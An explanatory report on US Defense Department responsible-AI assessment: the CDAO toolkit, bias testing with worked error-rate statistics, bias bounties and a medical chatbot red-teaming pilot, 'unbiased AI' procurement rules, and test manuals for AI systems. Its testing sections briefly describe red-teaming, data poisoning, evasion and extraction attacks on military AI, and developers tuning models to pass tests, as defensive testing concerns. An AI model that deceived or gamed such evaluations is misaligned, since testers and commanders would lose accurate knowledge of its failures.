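A good answer gives separate limits for missed failures and false alarms, and explains who chose them and why. "The model will be at least 95% accurate" would be an empty answer, because 960 of the 1,000 trucks do not fail in a given month, so a model that never flagged any truck would meet the target. The setting that found 36 failures would miss the target, with an accuracy of about 91%.

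Data specialists then examine how the supplier collected and labelled the data. CDAO's questions cover whether the sample represents the conditions of use, whether it is out of date and whether the team can establish the correct answer for each record. Correct answers are difficult to establish even for gearboxes, because mechanics sometimes replace a worn gearbox as a precaution and record it as a failure. A model trained on those records would partly learn the habits of particular workshops.

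The team records these findings in a data card, a short document that describes a dataset's origin, labels and gaps. A good card for the truck data would give the number of records from each climate and explain how the supplier separated failures from precautionary replacements, rather than state only that the data came from "official Army maintenance systems". CDAO's questions about unintended bias also belong to this stage.

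Before continuing development, the team must consider whether AI is suitable at all. It should compare the model with a simple rule, such as replacing every gearbox after a set mileage. If the rule finds almost as many failures, the Army could avoid the expense of a model that needs continual monitoring.

### Improve & Innovate

In this activity the team reduces the risks it has identified and looks for ways to improve the system beyond the minimum. The most relevant questions in CDAO's *RAI Toolkit* are those on design and buying. The toolkit asks whether the buyer has secured documentation, usage rights and access for auditing the model, and who is responsible if a purchased system goes wrong. It also asks whether the buyer and supplier have budgeted for user training, retraining, auditing and eventual retirement.

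The budget question is useful because many responsible-AI tasks come after the supplier has delivered the software, when a project may have no money left for them. Asking about the cost before signing a contract gives the programme manager a chance to budget for them.

For the trucks, the developers might show mechanics which sensor readings caused a flag, so the mechanics know where to look. They might also make the software return "no prediction" when a sensor is broken. The supplier would record the model's purpose, performance and known limits in a model card. In a good card, the supplier would disclose that it has not established the model's performance in Alaska, rather than make an empty claim that the model "follows industry best practice".

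The questions link to a catalogue of about 70 software tools, mostly open-source, which users can filter by role, ethical principle or stage of development. The developer of an object-recognition model might follow a link to a tool that detects inputs unlike the training data. CDAO connects this to the Governable principle, because detecting unfamiliar inputs can help to avoid unintended consequences. The truck team could use the same method to detect when readings from Alaska fall outside the range of the model's training data.

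CDAO's *RAI Tools List* presents the tools as examples, without endorsing them. A team still needs the usual approval before installing one on a military network. CDAO intended to replace many of the listed tools with ones built or acquired for the department.

### Evaluate Progress

CDAO asks whether testers have examined the components both separately and together. Testers should also test the system against natural disturbances, deliberate attacks, poisoned data, changes in conditions and human error. Where appropriate, they can use red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system fail, or pay people who find faults. Later in the toolkit, CDAO asks whether the system works on operational hardware and whether user training succeeded.

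AI test specialists would do most of this work on the trucks. They would compare the results with the limits the team set under Hone, then update the model card and the statements of concern. An entry such as "Robustness testing complete. Results satisfactory" would be uninformative. A good entry would be: "The model found 37 of 40 failures overall. With the oil-temperature sensor disconnected, it found 22, so it now makes no prediction without that sensor."

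A good entry would also record when a test was inconclusive. If the Alaska trucks fail at the same rate as the others, the testers will see only about 14 failures there in a year. Finding 12 of them would be encouraging but would not reliably show that the model meets its target in the cold. The team could keep routine inspections in Alaska until it has more evidence.

### Log for Traceability

The team must leave a record that others can follow after something goes wrong. CDAO asks whether users have a way to flag concerns, what protects whistleblowers, and how the team will find the root cause of a failure. It also asks for audits and for dashboards that let senior officials follow the project. When its work ends, the team passes on what it learned to later projects.

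For the trucks, a good incident procedure would use the form that mechanics already fill in after a breakdown, with added fields for the model's version number and whether the model had flagged the truck. It would also name the engineer who must investigate. An instruction that "users may contact the help desk" would not be enough, because the help desk might repair the software without connecting three similar breakdowns at different bases.

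### Detect via Continuous Monitoring

In the last activity, the team monitors the system in use for signs that its performance is getting worse. CDAO also places changes in how people use the system, retraining and plans for retirement under this activity. The main document is a monitoring plan, which should state what to measure, who examines the measurements and what result would make the team act.

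"The team will monitor performance continuously" is an empty plan because it has no measurement and no trigger for action. A better plan would be: "The maintenance officer counts unflagged failures every month. If there are more than eight, the unit returns to replacement by mileage until engineers find the cause."

Even this plan could miss a rise in false alarms. Once mechanics replace the gearboxes in flagged trucks, nobody can see whether those gearboxes would have failed, so false alarms could increase while breakdowns stayed low. To find out, the team would have to take apart a sample of the removed gearboxes. CDAO raises this issue earlier, under Hone, by asking teams whether feedback loops will require different metrics.

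### The generative-AI version

CDAO publicly launched a version for generative AI, the "GenAI Toolkit", in December 2024 and presented it as a way to carry out the department's *Guidelines & Guardrails* memo on governing such systems. The main addition was therefore a separate assessment tied to that policy, so that teams did not have to adapt the general questions themselves. The 2023 questions already covered some of the subject, including whether human feedback used to fine-tune a model had the same flaws as other training data.

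A separate version is useful because generated text is harder to score than a yes-or-no prediction. An AI office assistant's summary of a 60-page maintenance regulation can be accurate in every sentence and still omit an important exception. A team would have to decide whether that omission counts as an error and who will look for it. An instruction to "check all outputs" does not help if checking a summary means reading all 60 pages.

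### Use and effect

The toolkit is voluntary and, according to CDAO, has no legal or policy authority of its own. Directive 3000.09 comes closest to requiring it. Projects for weapons that go through senior review must show that they plan to follow the ethical principles, and they can use the toolkit's documents to do this but don't have to. An individual service or programme could require the toolkit under its own rules, but there is no department-wide requirement comparable to Britain's JSP 936.

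Self-assessment relies on the team that knows the system best, and people may describe weaknesses more frankly when nobody is going to grade them. But a team with a deadline has reason to rate its risks low and its tests satisfactory. The accountable person in the responsibility matrix approves the answers and may work for the same programme.

The public web version leaves no central record either. Users can work without an account and export their answers as a file. CDAO tells them that the website stores no responses, so their exported copies will be the only ones. This makes sense for security, because a list of a military system's weaknesses would interest an enemy. It also leaves CDAO without stored answers that could show how many teams finished an assessment or which questions they skipped.

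CDAO planned to collect better evidence. In February 2024, Johnson and Hanna proposed pilots and "mock reviews" of weapons, and wanted to track how responsible AI affected mission success. HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities*, a summary of Pentagon budget papers, lists several pilots and validation exercises among the aims for 2025 and 2026. These plans are not evidence that the toolkit improved any system.

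There are some signs that people outside CDAO have adopted the toolkit. Johnson and Hanna report that CDAO developed a version for NATO. The software supplier Pryon, in its marketing article *Implementing Federal GenAI Solutions (Expert Q&A)*, matches its own way of working to the toolkit's seven stages. This indicates that at least one company has picked up the toolkit's vocabulary, but a supplier can relabel its existing steps without changing them.

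Comparing similar projects that did and did not use the toolkit would provide better evidence. Researchers could count the serious faults each group found before deployment and those users found afterwards. Counting completed assessments would be much easier but would reveal very little, because the empty answers above would count as complete.

### Supporters and critics

Supporters, including the toolkit's chief architect, Matthew Johnson, argue that responsible AI speeds up adoption. Johnson says a system should do what it is supposed to do, avoid what it is not supposed to do, and earn its users' trust (Johnson 2025, in *Operationalizing AI Assurance*). He also points to shortages of staff who can assess AI and to immature testing methods. Shared questions and reusable documents would help with both.

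The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes using the toolkit's guidance to design measurements that match a mission's needs. This would address one of the toolkit's main gaps. Without benchmarks for common military uses, two teams with similar systems can choose different pass marks and both report success. CDAO promised in the first version that later ones would offer more guidance on benchmarks and test metrics for these uses.

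CDAO says a common objection to responsible AI is that it gets in the way of fighting. It replies that soldiers use a system more readily when they trust it. That is plausible for the truck model, because mechanics who see too many false alarms will soon ignore it. The argument is less convincing for a system whose users are already enthusiastic and cannot see its errors.

Johnson and Hanna also acknowledge that assessment processes can overwhelm a small team and often assume expert knowledge. Filters help, and so does a shorter version containing only the gates. By September 2025, Johnson was presenting a "Rapid Deployment Toolkit" of the most essential questions, described in almost the same words as the gate filter in the 2024 briefing. Teams are more likely to answer a short list, but the new name emphasises speed, whereas "gate" suggested a reason to stop.

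Other critics object that the toolkit demands too little because nobody outside the project has to read the answers, and this is the more serious weakness. The questions are good, and a conscientious team could use them to discover a bad metric or an untested climate before spending much money, but a careless team can answer them in an afternoon. GAO's October 2026 survey suggests that some teams still leave basic questions unanswered, such as how they will monitor a system after deployment.

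An outside reviewer could correct much of this without reading every page. For systems that could contribute to someone's death, the reviewer could compare the statements of concern, the error limits and the monitoring plan with the test results. The toolkit already produces these documents, but the department would need to give someone the authority to reject them.

### Maintenance and staffing in 2025 and 2026

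The toolkit was still available in 2026. In February, CDAO called it the Responsible AI Toolkit and described it as a minimum viable product. By August, CDAO was calling it the AI Assurance Toolkit and no longer described it as a minimum viable product. The new description still mentions the department's ethical principles and "potential risks", but omits the earlier reference to "ethical considerations". The toolkit remains a self-evaluation resource, and CDAO says it will keep updating it.

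Other pages look less well maintained, though the faults are small. CDAO's web page for the wider subject, *AI Assurance*, contained only the words "Coming Soon" in August 2026. The first group of questions directs teams looking for applicable laws to Gamechanger, a search engine for defence policies. CDAO planned to stop supporting that application in June 2026 and move the search to GenAI.mil.

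CDAO, the office behind the toolkit, has been through considerable upheaval. Its organisation chart from February 2025 shows a responsible-AI unit (CDAO, 2025). That August, CDAO lost its direct line to the deputy secretary, after a wave of departures among senior leaders and technical staff, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm*. DefenseScoop reported that, according to budget papers, the directorate of CDAO's chief technology officer "no longer exists or manages resources".

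Responsible-AI work continued through those changes. Johnson was still presenting planned features in September 2025, including automation and links to other standards. The National Cryptologic Foundation's late-2025 biography, *Dr. Matthew Kuan Johnson*, describes Johnson as chief of responsible AI, leading a division that builds assessment tools and leads red-teaming of the most advanced models. As of late 2026, it is unclear how large the division is or whether Johnson still leads it.

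According to HigherGov, the programme that paid for responsible AI and some other CDAO activities received about $13 million in 2024 and $9.3 million in 2025, and the department requested nothing for it in 2026. HigherGov also reports that officials were consolidating and realigning the responsible-AI money, so the work may still be funded under another budget line.

According to ExecutiveGov, the department said that CDAO's existing programmes would continue when the office became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026. The toolkit therefore appears to have survived, although its working website is weak evidence that a team is still working on it. Its future may depend on the common assessment framework that Congress required in the 2026 NDAA. The department could use the toolkit's questions as a starting point for that framework, which would give some of them the force they have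 lacked since 2023.

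## Testing for bias

A model is biased when its mistakes differ systematically between groups of people, places or conditions. If a model misidentifies 2% of civilian trucks as military on the coast and 6% in the mountains, drivers in the mountains face three times the risk of being misidentified. A single accuracy figure for the whole country would not show this difference.

*Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), defines bias more narrowly, as unintended and unfair treatment of groups of people. Testers need the broader definition, because a model that fails in snow is dangerous even if it treats every social group alike.

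### How bias gets into a model

Developers train models on whatever images and records they can get, and these are rarely representative of the places where the models will be used. SIPRI gives the example of a detector that misses wheelchair users near a target because its training images included none. News photographs can also bias a model if they show more dark-skinned than white terrorists. Training a model to recognise surrender is harder still, because surrender happens rarely and few images of it exist.

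Labels, the answers that people attach to training examples, are another source of bias. Suppose analysts labelled pickup trucks in one district as military because insurgents drove them there last year. A model trained on those labels would classify farmers' pickups as military too.

Developers also rely on proxies, which are indirect signs of something they cannot measure. No sensor detects membership of an armed group, so a developer might use prepaid phone cards, or groups of men moving with weapons, as proxies for it. But in some communities ordinary people use prepaid phones, and men carry guns to hunt or to celebrate. Proxies can also miss people, so a system that estimates the number of civilians from phone activity will undercount a village where few people own phones.

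A system can also become biased after development if the place or the population changes. A model trained on summer data may be used in winter, or a quiet road may fill with cars as families flee. According to SIPRI, the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16% in peacetime to as much as 30% during a conflict, so data from before a war go out of date even if they were once representative. Some systems also learn from their users and can come to reflect one officer's preferences.

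### Error rates, calibration and paired prompts

To test an image classifier, engineers run it on examples whose correct answers they know. For a model that looks for military vehicles, they calculate two rates:

- The false-positive rate is the share of civilian vehicles that the model wrongly flags as military.
- The false-negative rate is the share of military vehicles that the model misses. Sensitivity is the share it finds, so a false-negative rate of 5% means a sensitivity of 95%.

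They calculate both rates separately for each region, season or other condition that might matter, and compare the results.

The type of error that endangers civilians depends on how the model is used. If it is used to detect targets, a false positive could get a civilian killed. If it is used to count civilians near a target, the dangerous error is a false negative, because the commander will expect less harm than the attack will cause.

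Many models also give a score, such as "80% likely to be military". The model is well calibrated if about 80 of every 100 vehicles with that score are military. A model can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in one place. If only 50 of every 100 vehicles with that score in the mountains are military, an officer who trusts the score there will be wrong far more often than they expect.

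Testers often use paired prompts to test language models for bias. They send two requests that are identical except for one detail, such as a patient's sex, and check whether the answer changes when it should not. A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so testers also need to repeat the prompts to measure how much the answers vary when the request stays the same.

Suppose testers write 100 pairs of invented medical cases, each with a man and a woman who have the same symptoms. The model gives both patients the same advice in 88 pairs, recommends urgent care only for the man in 10, and recommends it only for the woman in 2. If sex made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. This is fair evidence that the model treats men and women differently, but a doctor still has to decide whether that is a mistake, since some illnesses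 affect men and women differently. The 88 matching pairs may also include advice that is wrong for both patients.

### A vehicle classifier in two regions

In this example with invented figures, engineers test a vehicle classifier on 200 civilian vehicles in each of two regions. It wrongly flags 4 in the north, a false-positive rate of 2%, and 12 in the south, a rate of 6%. The difference is 4 percentage points.

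With so few errors, luck could explain some of the gap. Engineers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would include the true value in about 95% of repeated tests. They start with the standard error of the difference:

√(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 200 + 0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.0195

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 3.8 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 0.2 to 7.8. The classifier probably does worse in the south, but the gap could be trivial or almost twice as large as measured. Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold. If the engineers tested 2,000 vehicles in each region and found the same rates, the interval would narrow to 2.8–5.2 points.

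A gap of four points has a large effect when military vehicles are rare. Suppose 10,000 vehicles pass through each region, 100 of them are military, and the classifier's sensitivity is 95% in both.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles correctly flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Civilian vehicles wrongly flagged | 198 | 594 |
| Total flags | 293 | 689 |
| Precision (share of flags that are correct) | 32% | 14% |

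About one flag in three is correct in the north, compared with one in seven in the south, but the officer sees the same coloured box on the screen in both.

Precision also depends on how common military vehicles are. If 1,000 of the 10,000 vehicles in the north were military, precision there would be 84% at the same error rates as before. A model can have equal error rates in two regions and still be much less trustworthy in the one with fewer military vehicles. The buyer has to decide before testing begins which of these measures should be equal, or at least good enough.

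The army could raise the threshold for flagging in the south, but the classifier would then miss more military vehicles. Retraining on more images from the south might be better, but the engineers would first need to know why the model does worse there. They cannot tell from the error rates whether the cause is haze, the camera's angle or a local make of truck.

Wrong labels are harder to detect, because if the analysts who labelled the test images made the same mistakes as those who labelled the training images, the classifier would score well by repeating them. Testers also find only the differences they look for. But splitting the 400 vehicles by region, season, and day or night leaves 25 in each of 16 groups, too few to detect a four-point gap reliably. With so many comparisons, some gaps will also appear by chance.

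A model with equal error rates can still be unfit for use. A classifier that wrongly flagged 12 of 200 civilian vehicles in each region would pass a test for regional bias, but about six in seven of its flags would be wrong.

### Research on bias in targeting

SIPRI brought 15 experts together in Stockholm in February 2025 to work through hypothetical attacks, and interviewed five experts. In one of the hypothetical attacks, loitering munitions searched for weapons stores and temporary command centres. A weapons store is military by nature, but an ordinary building becomes a command centre only through its use, so the system has to interpret how people move around it. It might mistake a religious gathering for enemy activity. The participants thought bias was a greater risk for targets that are defined by their use.

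In another case, developers had trained a munition not to attack anyone holding both arms above their head, but people in some cultures may surrender differently. The participants broadly agreed that a weapon unable to recognise those other signs of surrender could not lawfully attack people.

No rule of international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, mentions bias, but an army that misidentifies civilians because of bias may break the rule requiring it to distinguish them from combatants. If it fails to count civilians near a target, it may break the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. SIPRI argues that much depends on whether the army could reasonably have foreseen the bias, and that negligence may be enough to breach the duty to take precautions.

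In such a case, a ministry that had measured a 6% false-positive rate in the south could hardly argue that errors there were unforeseeable. Avoiding this problem by not testing might itself be negligent.

Lawyers disagree about how far the law restricts target profiles, the descriptions that a system uses to recognise a lawful target. Some stress that armed forces have broad discretion. Others reply that a general profile based on age, sex or habits is hard to reconcile with the duty to assess each target in its context. The law is also unsettled on whether the ban on "adverse distinction", which forbids discrimination by race, religion, sex and similar criteria, applies to attacks as well as to the treatment of prisoners.

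Most of the experts SIPRI consulted would keep autonomous weapons out of populated areas and limit their targets to objects that are military by nature. For decision-support systems, SIPRI recommends giving users enough time to check recommendations against other sources. It also recommends using training data from the place where a system will be used, but collecting that data may mean more surveillance of the people who live there. Some government representatives told SIPRI they would never buy a system without access to its training data. That rule would be hard to keep if the system runs on a commercial company's general-purpose model.

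SIPRI's cases are plausible but hypothetical, and its report has no measured error rates from a real targeting system. It explains how bias could lead to an unlawful attack, but not how often it does. Governments still take the risk seriously. Britain has named discriminatory outcomes from skewed data as a particular concern with military AI. Nine countries, including Canada, Germany and Ireland, submitted a joint paper on bias in autonomous weapons to UN talks in 2024.

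### The 2024 bias bounties

The Pentagon's best-known public exercises on bias have tested chatbots. CDAO adapted the "bug bounty", in which a company pays outsiders who find security flaws in its software, to look for bias. Its first bias bounty ran from 29 January to 27 February 2024 and examined open-source chatbots, MeriTalk reported. The public could take part without coding experience, according to HSToday. Two companies, ConductorAI and Bugcrowd, scored the entries and distributed $24,000 in prizes (Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems*, 2024).

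The organisers defined bias as a disproportionate effect on a class of people that federal law protects. That definition would presumably not cover a chatbot that gave worse answers about Arctic equipment than desert equipment, although this gap could matter more to a soldier in Alaska.

A bias bounty is good at finding problems that the developers never thought of, because outsiders try unusual things, but it is a poor way to measure how common those problems are. Participants earn money only for biased answers, so 100 winning entries could come from 500 conversations or 500,000.

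Craig Martell, then the head of CDAO, said the outcome could have a powerful effect on the department's AI policies. The department said only that it "may consider" the results as a basis for research and recommendations. CDAO does not appear to have published the results, and it is unclear whether a second bounty, planned with BiasBounty.AI, took place.

CDAO's understaffed Responsible AI Division led the bounties. It shared lessons with the rest of the department through a working council, which did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Even a useful finding would therefore have had trouble reaching the people who could act on it.

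### The military-medicine pilot

CDAO's next exercise was closer to real work. In autumn 2024, more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts tested three popular language models on summarising clinical notes and answering questions as a medical advice chatbot. The participants came from the Defense Health Agency, the military's medical university and the armed services, according to the Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025). Humane Intelligence, a technology nonprofit, ran the exercise with help from the office that buys the military's health software (Defense One's *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services*, 2025).

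The volunteer participants wrote prompts that imitated real situations, such as a doctor asking for a summary of a patient's record, but used fictional cases to protect patients' privacy. The organisers hid the models' names so that nobody would judge a model by its reputation.

The Pentagon announced on 2 January 2025 that the participants had recorded more than 800 findings of possible vulnerabilities and biases. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that these included demographic bias that could affect military healthcare (*Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases’*, 2025). The department gave no examples and did not name the models it had tested.

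The department did not publish the number of conversations, how many of the 800 findings were duplicates, how many concerned bias rather than other weaknesses, or a comparison of the three models. Without those details, it is hard to know how worrying the findings are. A summary that leaves out a woman's chest pain and one that gets a patient's rank wrong could each count as one finding.

The exercise still had advantages over the bounty. Clinicians can recognise bad medical advice that a member of the public would miss, and they were testing tasks the department was considering. A hospital deciding whether to use such a chatbot would now have good reason to test its answers for different groups of patients.

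CDAO planned to turn the results into benchmark datasets, which are sets of standard questions for testing later products. Buyers could then run the same questions on every new model and calculate error rates, which the pilot alone did not provide. CDAO was also writing a playbook to help other parts of the department run similar exercises. It is unclear whether the datasets or the playbook reached the people who buy medical software.

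Officials also gave an assurance that the department would follow the risk-management practices required by the White House's national security memorandum on AI if it put the two tools into use and they counted as covered AI under the memorandum. The White House rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance in June 2026, so the assurance now refers to requirements that are no longer in force. The White House ordered a replacement policy within 90 days.

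The department's newer work is on tools for testing many models quickly. In March 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit and the office that coordinates US intelligence agencies asked companies for a "harness" that could run any supplier's model through the same government benchmarks (Peck, *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*, 2026). It would compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together, and simulate failing networks. The unit also required the harness to be fair, meaning fair to suppliers. The harness could also test for differences between patients or regions if someone wrote benchmarks for that purpose.

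### "Bias" as ideological slant

Since July 2025, federal buying rules have used "bias" mainly to mean political slant. That month President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for large language models:

- Truth-seeking: a model should answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty when information is incomplete or contradictory.
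- Ideological neutrality: a model should not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers should not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The neutrality principle forbids developers from deliberately adding political views to a model, while SIPRI is concerned with bias that nobody intended. A company could honestly declare that it had added no such views even if its model gave women worse medical advice. The truth-seeking principle might catch some of that advice, but only if someone checked its accuracy.

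In December 2025, Vought, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, turned the order into buying rules. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for federal agencies. An agency buying a language model must now ask the supplier for:

- its policy on acceptable use;
- a model, system or data card;
- guides or tutorials for users;
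- a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

The agency can ask for more if the intended use calls for it, including the hidden instructions that guide the model's answers, its content filters, any changes made to satisfy foreign regulations, and the results of bias tests. Vought suggests paired prompts on political topics as an example of such a test. Bias test results are optional, so an agency can meet the minimum by collecting documents without running any test of its own.

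National security systems are exempt, although Vought encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

The Pentagon set itself a stricter requirement in its January 2026 AI strategy, which barred models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers (Department of War, 2026). The strategy gave CDAO 90 days to establish benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a primary criterion in buying AI. This order has no exemption for national security systems. It is unclear whether CDAO met the April deadline.

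The White House memorandum of June 2026 extended the policy to the wider national security establishment, which may not develop or use AI to "embed ideological bias". Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though waivers of up to a year are allowed. But Small Wars Journal points out that the ban on bias has no dedicated oversight body or reporting duty to enforce it.

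John Tenaglia, who runs the department's contracting policy, issued detailed instructions to contracting staff only in October 2026, as Harper reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes three templates, one each for choosing which documents to request, inviting bids and writing the contract. A supplier has 15 business days to respond to written notice that an answer appears non-compliant. The requirement is a material term of the contract, so the department has grounds to act if the supplier refuses to correct the problem.

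Compliance is mandatory, but officials may adapt the wording to a purchase's complexity and risk. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* notes that DefenseScoop's account does not cover how the guidance treats national security systems.

By contrast, the General Services Administration removed most references to "unbiased AI principles" from its standard clause the same month after industry objected, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Suppliers must instead make "reasonable efforts" to build models that answer factually. The government may run its own tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time. A company selling the same chatbot to the Army and to a civilian agency could therefore face different standards.

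### The argument over neutrality

The administration argues that the government should not buy models that sacrifice truth and accuracy to ideology. There is a military case for this. An intelligence summary that omits an inconvenient fact can mislead a commander whatever the politics behind the omission, and a model that flags uncertainty is more useful than one that guesses. The documents that suppliers must provide could also help buyers find faults unrelated to politics.

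Critics doubt that anyone can measure neutrality. FedScoop's *OMB lays out requirements for agencies to prevent ‘woke AI’* cites a Stanford paper that called true political neutrality in AI "theoretically and practically impossible". It also reports that some technology experts fear the administration wants to control what AI tools tell people. The R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes a critic of the Pentagon's objectivity criterion who called the 90-day deadline unrealistic for such a difficult problem.

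When testing for bias with paired prompts, a tester has to establish the facts before interpreting a difference between the answers. Suppose a tester asks a model to assess speeches by two politicians, one from each party, and the model criticises one speech more harshly. If that speech contained more false statements, the harsher answer was the truthful one, and equal treatment would have broken the truth-seeking principle. For some military questions, such as whether an enemy is preparing to attack, the facts may not be available until afterwards.

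A civilian study suggests that models may differ in important ways that do not look political. In *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) gave several commercial models the same checklist and the same 91 model policies, then repeated the analysis on 883 other documents about AI governance. ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely as Grok to recognise that a policy had several aims. When the models read a rule on exporting AI technology, Grok treated it mainly as an export control and missed safety and oversight provisions that the other two found.

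The study does not establish why the models differed, and an update could change the results. It is still a useful warning for a military buyer. A staff officer who used one of these models to summarise a long directive might never learn about a safeguard the model left out, even if the model had passed every test of political balance.

Lyskawa (2026) argues in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* that the Pentagon's guidance could also discourage smaller companies from bidding, because officials could apply its broad language unevenly. A large AI company already publishes model cards and employs lawyers who can answer a notice within 15 days, but a small supplier that has adapted someone else's model may not have the information it needs to respond.

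A bigger problem is that the rules focus on language models. OMB's requirements would not automatically cover the vehicle classifier in the two-region example, which is not a language model and would probably be exempt anyway as part of a targeting system. Its buyer would not have to explain why it makes three times as many false identifications in the south, although they would have to explain how a chatbot for the same headquarters handles political questions.

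The Pentagon's older Equitable principle covers that difference, and the January strategy did not repeal it. But the strategy declared that diversity, equity and inclusion have no place in the department, and ordered CDAO to revise existing AI guidance accordingly. A cautious programme manager might avoid any test with "bias" in its name. Comparing error rates by region, season or type of patient is ordinary performance testing, and the department could require it in contracts without taking a position on ideology.

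## Testing reliability and human control before fielding

Before a military AI system enters service, testers need to compare its error rates between regions and find out how often it fails, how it behaves when an enemy interferes with it, and whether its users can notice a mistake in time to stop it. The most detailed American rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which DOT&E wrote for AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

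The manual covers operational testing and live-fire testing, the American term for checking how well equipment survives attack and how well weapons destroy their targets. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) until methods for testing them mature. The manual therefore does not cover a chatbot that helps staff plan an operation, although general software-testing rules still apply to it.

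The Department of Defense has separate guidance on developmental testing, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). A presentation on the guidebook by CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, explains that AI needs its own test methods because testers cannot predict all of a model's outputs and because a change in the input too small to notice can alter the result.

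CDAO (2024) divides testing into four kinds, covering the model, its integration with other equipment, its integration with people, and its use in operations. A loitering munition that recognises tanks would go through all four.

### Testing the model and the complete system

The manual separates the data for a model into four sets:

- Developers use training data to teach the model. Nobody may use these data to judge how it will perform in operations.
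- Developers use validation data to check what the model has learned and to adjust its settings.
- Developers and testers share the test data, so that both measure the finished model in the same way.
- Testers keep the independent test data to themselves.

Testers withhold the independent data because developers who have seen it can tune a model to pass the test. No item in this set may appear in the others, and the set must include unfamiliar conditions and faulty inputs. For the munition, testers might choose burnt-out tanks, tanks under camouflage nets, tractors and blurred frames. They should also keep all the frames from a flight in the same set. Two frames taken half a second apart in the same video are different images, but testing a model on one after training it on the other is practically the same as reusing the training data.

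Testers also need access to the training data so that they can measure how much their own examples differ from it. The programme manager has to arrange this access, and the manual tells testers to help write the contract terms that make it possible. Training a model twice on the same data can produce two models that behave differently, so a test result applies only to the trained model that was tested.

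A model that does well on stored images may do worse inside a weapon. Engineers often compress a model to fit a small processor, and the compressed version can give different answers. A munition also keeps moving while the model runs. If it flies at 40 metres per second and the model takes 0.8 seconds to recognise a vehicle, it travels 32 metres before the autopilot gets the answer. For these reasons, the manual requires testers to examine the model together with the other components, any other models and the human operators.

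Some conditions are too rare or dangerous to create on a test range. For these, testers can combine real equipment with people in simulators and computer-generated forces, which is called "live, virtual, constructive" testing. They must first check the simulation against reality, because a simulated forest without wind or shadows could make a munition look better than it is.

The manual tells operational testers to measure how often the system does its task correctly when soldiers use it, how often it does something unintended and how quickly it responds. They must also find out whether users can predict what the system will do and react when it behaves unexpectedly. The manual refers testers to the responsible-AI toolkit for the five ethical principles. The manual sets no numerical pass marks, so each programme has to choose its own.

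### Jamming and deception

Red teams then try to make the system fail. The manual requires live-fire tests to include attacks on the AI itself, such as data poisoning, which corrupts the data a model learns from, and evasion, which deceives the model in use. Testers must also consider attempts to extract information from the system, which could help an enemy deceive it more effectively.

A red team could test the munition against a radio jammer, false satellite-navigation signals, inflatable tanks and a pattern painted on the roof of a bus. The team should record whether the munition recognises the target and what it does next. A munition that has lost its position may be unable to determine whether it is still inside the box the operator drew on the map. Breaking off the attack would be a safe response, but continuing on its last position estimate could take it into a village.

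Testers cannot try every combination of conditions. Ten conditions with three settings each, such as clear, hazy or dark, produce 59,049 combinations. The manual mentions combinatorial testing, which systematically covers interactions between conditions. Covering every pair of settings at least once takes fewer than 20 well-chosen trials. This is an efficient way to find faults that two conditions cause together, such as haze with a jammed radio. It does not show how often the munition will fail in use, because testers chose the trials to expose faults, not to represent typical conditions.

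### How many trials are enough

Estimating a failure rate takes many more trials. If a system fails in a proportion *p* of its uses, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose testers want to show that the failure rate is below 1%. A system that failed exactly 1% of the time would get through 299 trials without failure slightly less than 5% of the time:

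0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

If a system completes 299 trials without a failure, testers can state with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below a limit ten times lower takes roughly ten times as many trials.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Time at 10 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 30 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 300 days |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | More than 8 years |

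If a system has not failed in testing, testers can roughly estimate its highest plausible failure rate by dividing three by the number of trials. After 50 flights without a failure, the rate could still be as high as about 6%.

A test can continue after a failure, but it has to be longer. To support the same claim that the failure rate is below 1%, testers need 473 trials with no more than one failure, or 628 with no more than two. They have to choose the rule in advance. If a team restarts the count after every failure, a system that fails 1% of the time has about a 40% chance of completing 299 trials in a row without a failure within ten attempts, even if the engineers have fixed nothing.

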